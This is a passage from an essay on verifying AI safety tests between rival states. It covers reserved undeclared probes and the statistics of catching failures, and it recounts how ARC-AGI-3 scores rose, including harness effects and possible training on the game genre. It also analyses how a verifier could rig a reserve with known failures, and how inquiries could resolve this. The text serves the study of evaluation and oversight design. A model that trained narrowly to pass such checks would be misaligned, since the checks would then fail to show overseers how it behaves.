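Suppose 60 of the 1,200 probes are reserved, and all 60 are questions about attached documents, which the model fails 5 percent of the time. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent. Reserving these probes barely weakens the declared part of the test, since a clean result on the other 1,140 gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.26 percent, instead of the 0.25 percent that all 1,200 would give.

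A reserve of this size can reliably find only fairly common failures. If the model failed on 1 percent of document questions, 60 probes would have a 45 percent chance of catching at least one failure. The verifier also has to guess which kinds of request to test. If it spread the 60 probes over six unfamiliar kinds, ten for each, and the model failed on 5 percent of requests of just one kind, the chance of catching a failure would be about 40 percent.

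A reserve, though, can test cases that have zero probability under the declared distribution P, which more draws from P cannot do. It may also discourage the developer from training narrowly on the agreed program beforehand, since doing so is riskier when some of the questions will come from elsewhere. Audit questions in school exams work for the same reason.

### What happened to ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation tried something similar after it concluded that developers had overfitted the first two versions of its puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3*, released in March 2026, consists of small games on a grid. The player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions.

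There are 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for the Foundation's competition. In the previous version, public puzzles outnumbered private ones by about ten to one. The Foundation made the public games easier and describes the private ones as "intentionally out-of-distribution", with game mechanics that overlap little with the public set. It also checked that the games differed from each other. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as their separate solutions combined.

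To keep the unfamiliar games fair, the Foundation gave each one to ten members of the public and included it only if at least two of them finished it on their first encounter. The tested companies can't see the private games, but they know that untrained people have solved every one.

An early experiment gave some support to the design. The Foundation had researchers it hired use three public games to build a harness, the software that manages a model's memory and actions. They then tried it on public games they hadn't seen. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on one game, but on another the model scored 0 with or without it. ARC Prize (2026) reports that an entrant in the 2026 competition also said results on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard scores.

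The private games didn't stay difficult for long. These are scores on the semi-private set in 2026:

| Month | Model | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official | 0.50% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | Official | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Official ("Standard harness") | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

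ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives the May figure, and its *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the figure for Opus 5 at the "High" reasoning setting. The official set-up is deliberately minimal and the same for every company. In July it discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each move, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains. OpenAI objected, and reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that keeping the reasoning and summarising old context tripled the model's scores.

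ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the Provider Adapter, which allows such features. Astra's 99.9 percent and Sol's 7.8 percent, which news outlets widely compared, come from different set-ups, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. In the same set-up, Astra scored 62.7 percent and Sol 7.8 percent. Astra scored 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

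Later models have done about as well. By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100 percent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7. The list doesn't name the set-up, but it has GPT-6 at 99.95 percent, so these are probably Provider Adapter results.

On the official set-up, the best score rose from half a percent to 63 percent in about six months. Developers had never seen the games used in the test, which were meant to be unlike the published ones. Either models got better at unfamiliar problems in general, or developers trained them on large numbers of similar games. The second explanation doesn't require a leak, because the format of the games is public.

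The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* offers a little outside evidence on this from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller there than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training on that genre of game, though he can't tell what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, the Foundation's president, replied that the results don't rule out broader gains in reasoning.

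The evidence covers one model and a few puzzles, and does not bear on Astra. ARC Prize considers Astra a real step towards generalisation, but adds that the games are narrow in format, with fixed rules and closed-ended goals.

If two states publish the format of their reserved tests and hide just the content, the tests may stay useful for only months. A verifier would also need to vary the format and replace its reserved probes often. The ARC-AGI-3 scores don't show whether reserved safety probes would catch anything, because ARC-AGI-3 measures whether a model can win a game it is trying to win, whereas a safety test measures whether a model holds back from something it may be able to do.

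### The tested party's objection

The tested state will say that an undeclared part brings back the rigged test that the specification was supposed to prevent.

A verifier can make a model look much less safe than it is by filling the reserve with requests it already knows the model fails. Suppose the verifier can query a public version of the rival's model, which fails on 1 percent of some unusual kind of request. The verifier tries 10,000 such requests in private, finds about 100 failures, and puts 60 of them in the reserve. If the frozen model is similar, it will fail nearly all 60, although it handles 99 percent of such requests safely. Even if the verifier chose the 60 requests without trying them first, the test would be harsh if one failure counted as a violation, since a model with a 1 percent failure rate has a 45 percent chance of failing at least one of them.

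Giving both sides equal reserves may produce some restraint, since each state would hesitate to abuse its own for fear of the same treatment. But it wouldn't make them equally powerful. A state with better testers would find more failures with its 60 probes, and a state with few important models of its own would have little to lose. If both cheated, each would announce that the other's model had failed, and nobody would learn how safe either model was.

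Publishing the reserved probes afterwards is more useful. The verifier would commit to them before it gets access to the frozen model, and release them after the test along with the responses and the results for some reference models. Other governments could then check whether each probe tested an agreed behaviour and whether the grading was fair. But they couldn't see the 9,940 requests that the verifier tried and left out, so they couldn't tell whether it picked a probe at random or because the model fails it.

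Publication also uses up the reserve and tells attackers what works, so the verifier should first give the developer time to fix the problem.

The third reply, that a reserved failure should lead to an inquiry and not count as a breach, deals with the selection problem best. Choosing probes unfairly makes the failure rate meaningless, but the model still gave each failing response. The states can therefore ignore the rate and investigate the failures themselves.

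In an inquiry, they would write a procedure for generating the kind of request that failed, then use the joint seed to draw 200 fresh probes from it, with four failures allowed. The model in the rigging example, which fails on 1 percent of such requests, would pass about 95 percent of the time, while a model that fails on 5 percent would pass only about 3 percent of the time. The first state would have lost some time and suffered some embarrassment over the rigged reserve, but an honest reserve would have uncovered a real weakness.

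The two sides could still disagree about what counts as "the kind of request that failed." The verifier would want to define the category narrowly around the probes the model failed, which raises the failure rate, and the tested state would want a broader definition to lower it. A neutral panel could decide, or the states could agree in advance how much of a failed probe (its topic, disguise and format) the new procedure must preserve. Either side could also use inquiries to harass the other, so the agreement would need to limit how many each can open in a year.

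A tested state could also stall. After the West Virginia measurements, Volkswagen spent more than a year attributing the excess emissions to technical problems and unusual driving conditions. It admitted the cheating in September 2015, when American regulators were refusing to approve its 2016 diesels. No regulator has that power over a rival state. The agreement would have to set a deadline for the inquiry, define a refusal to finish it as a breach, and specify whether the developer may keep offering the model in the meantime.
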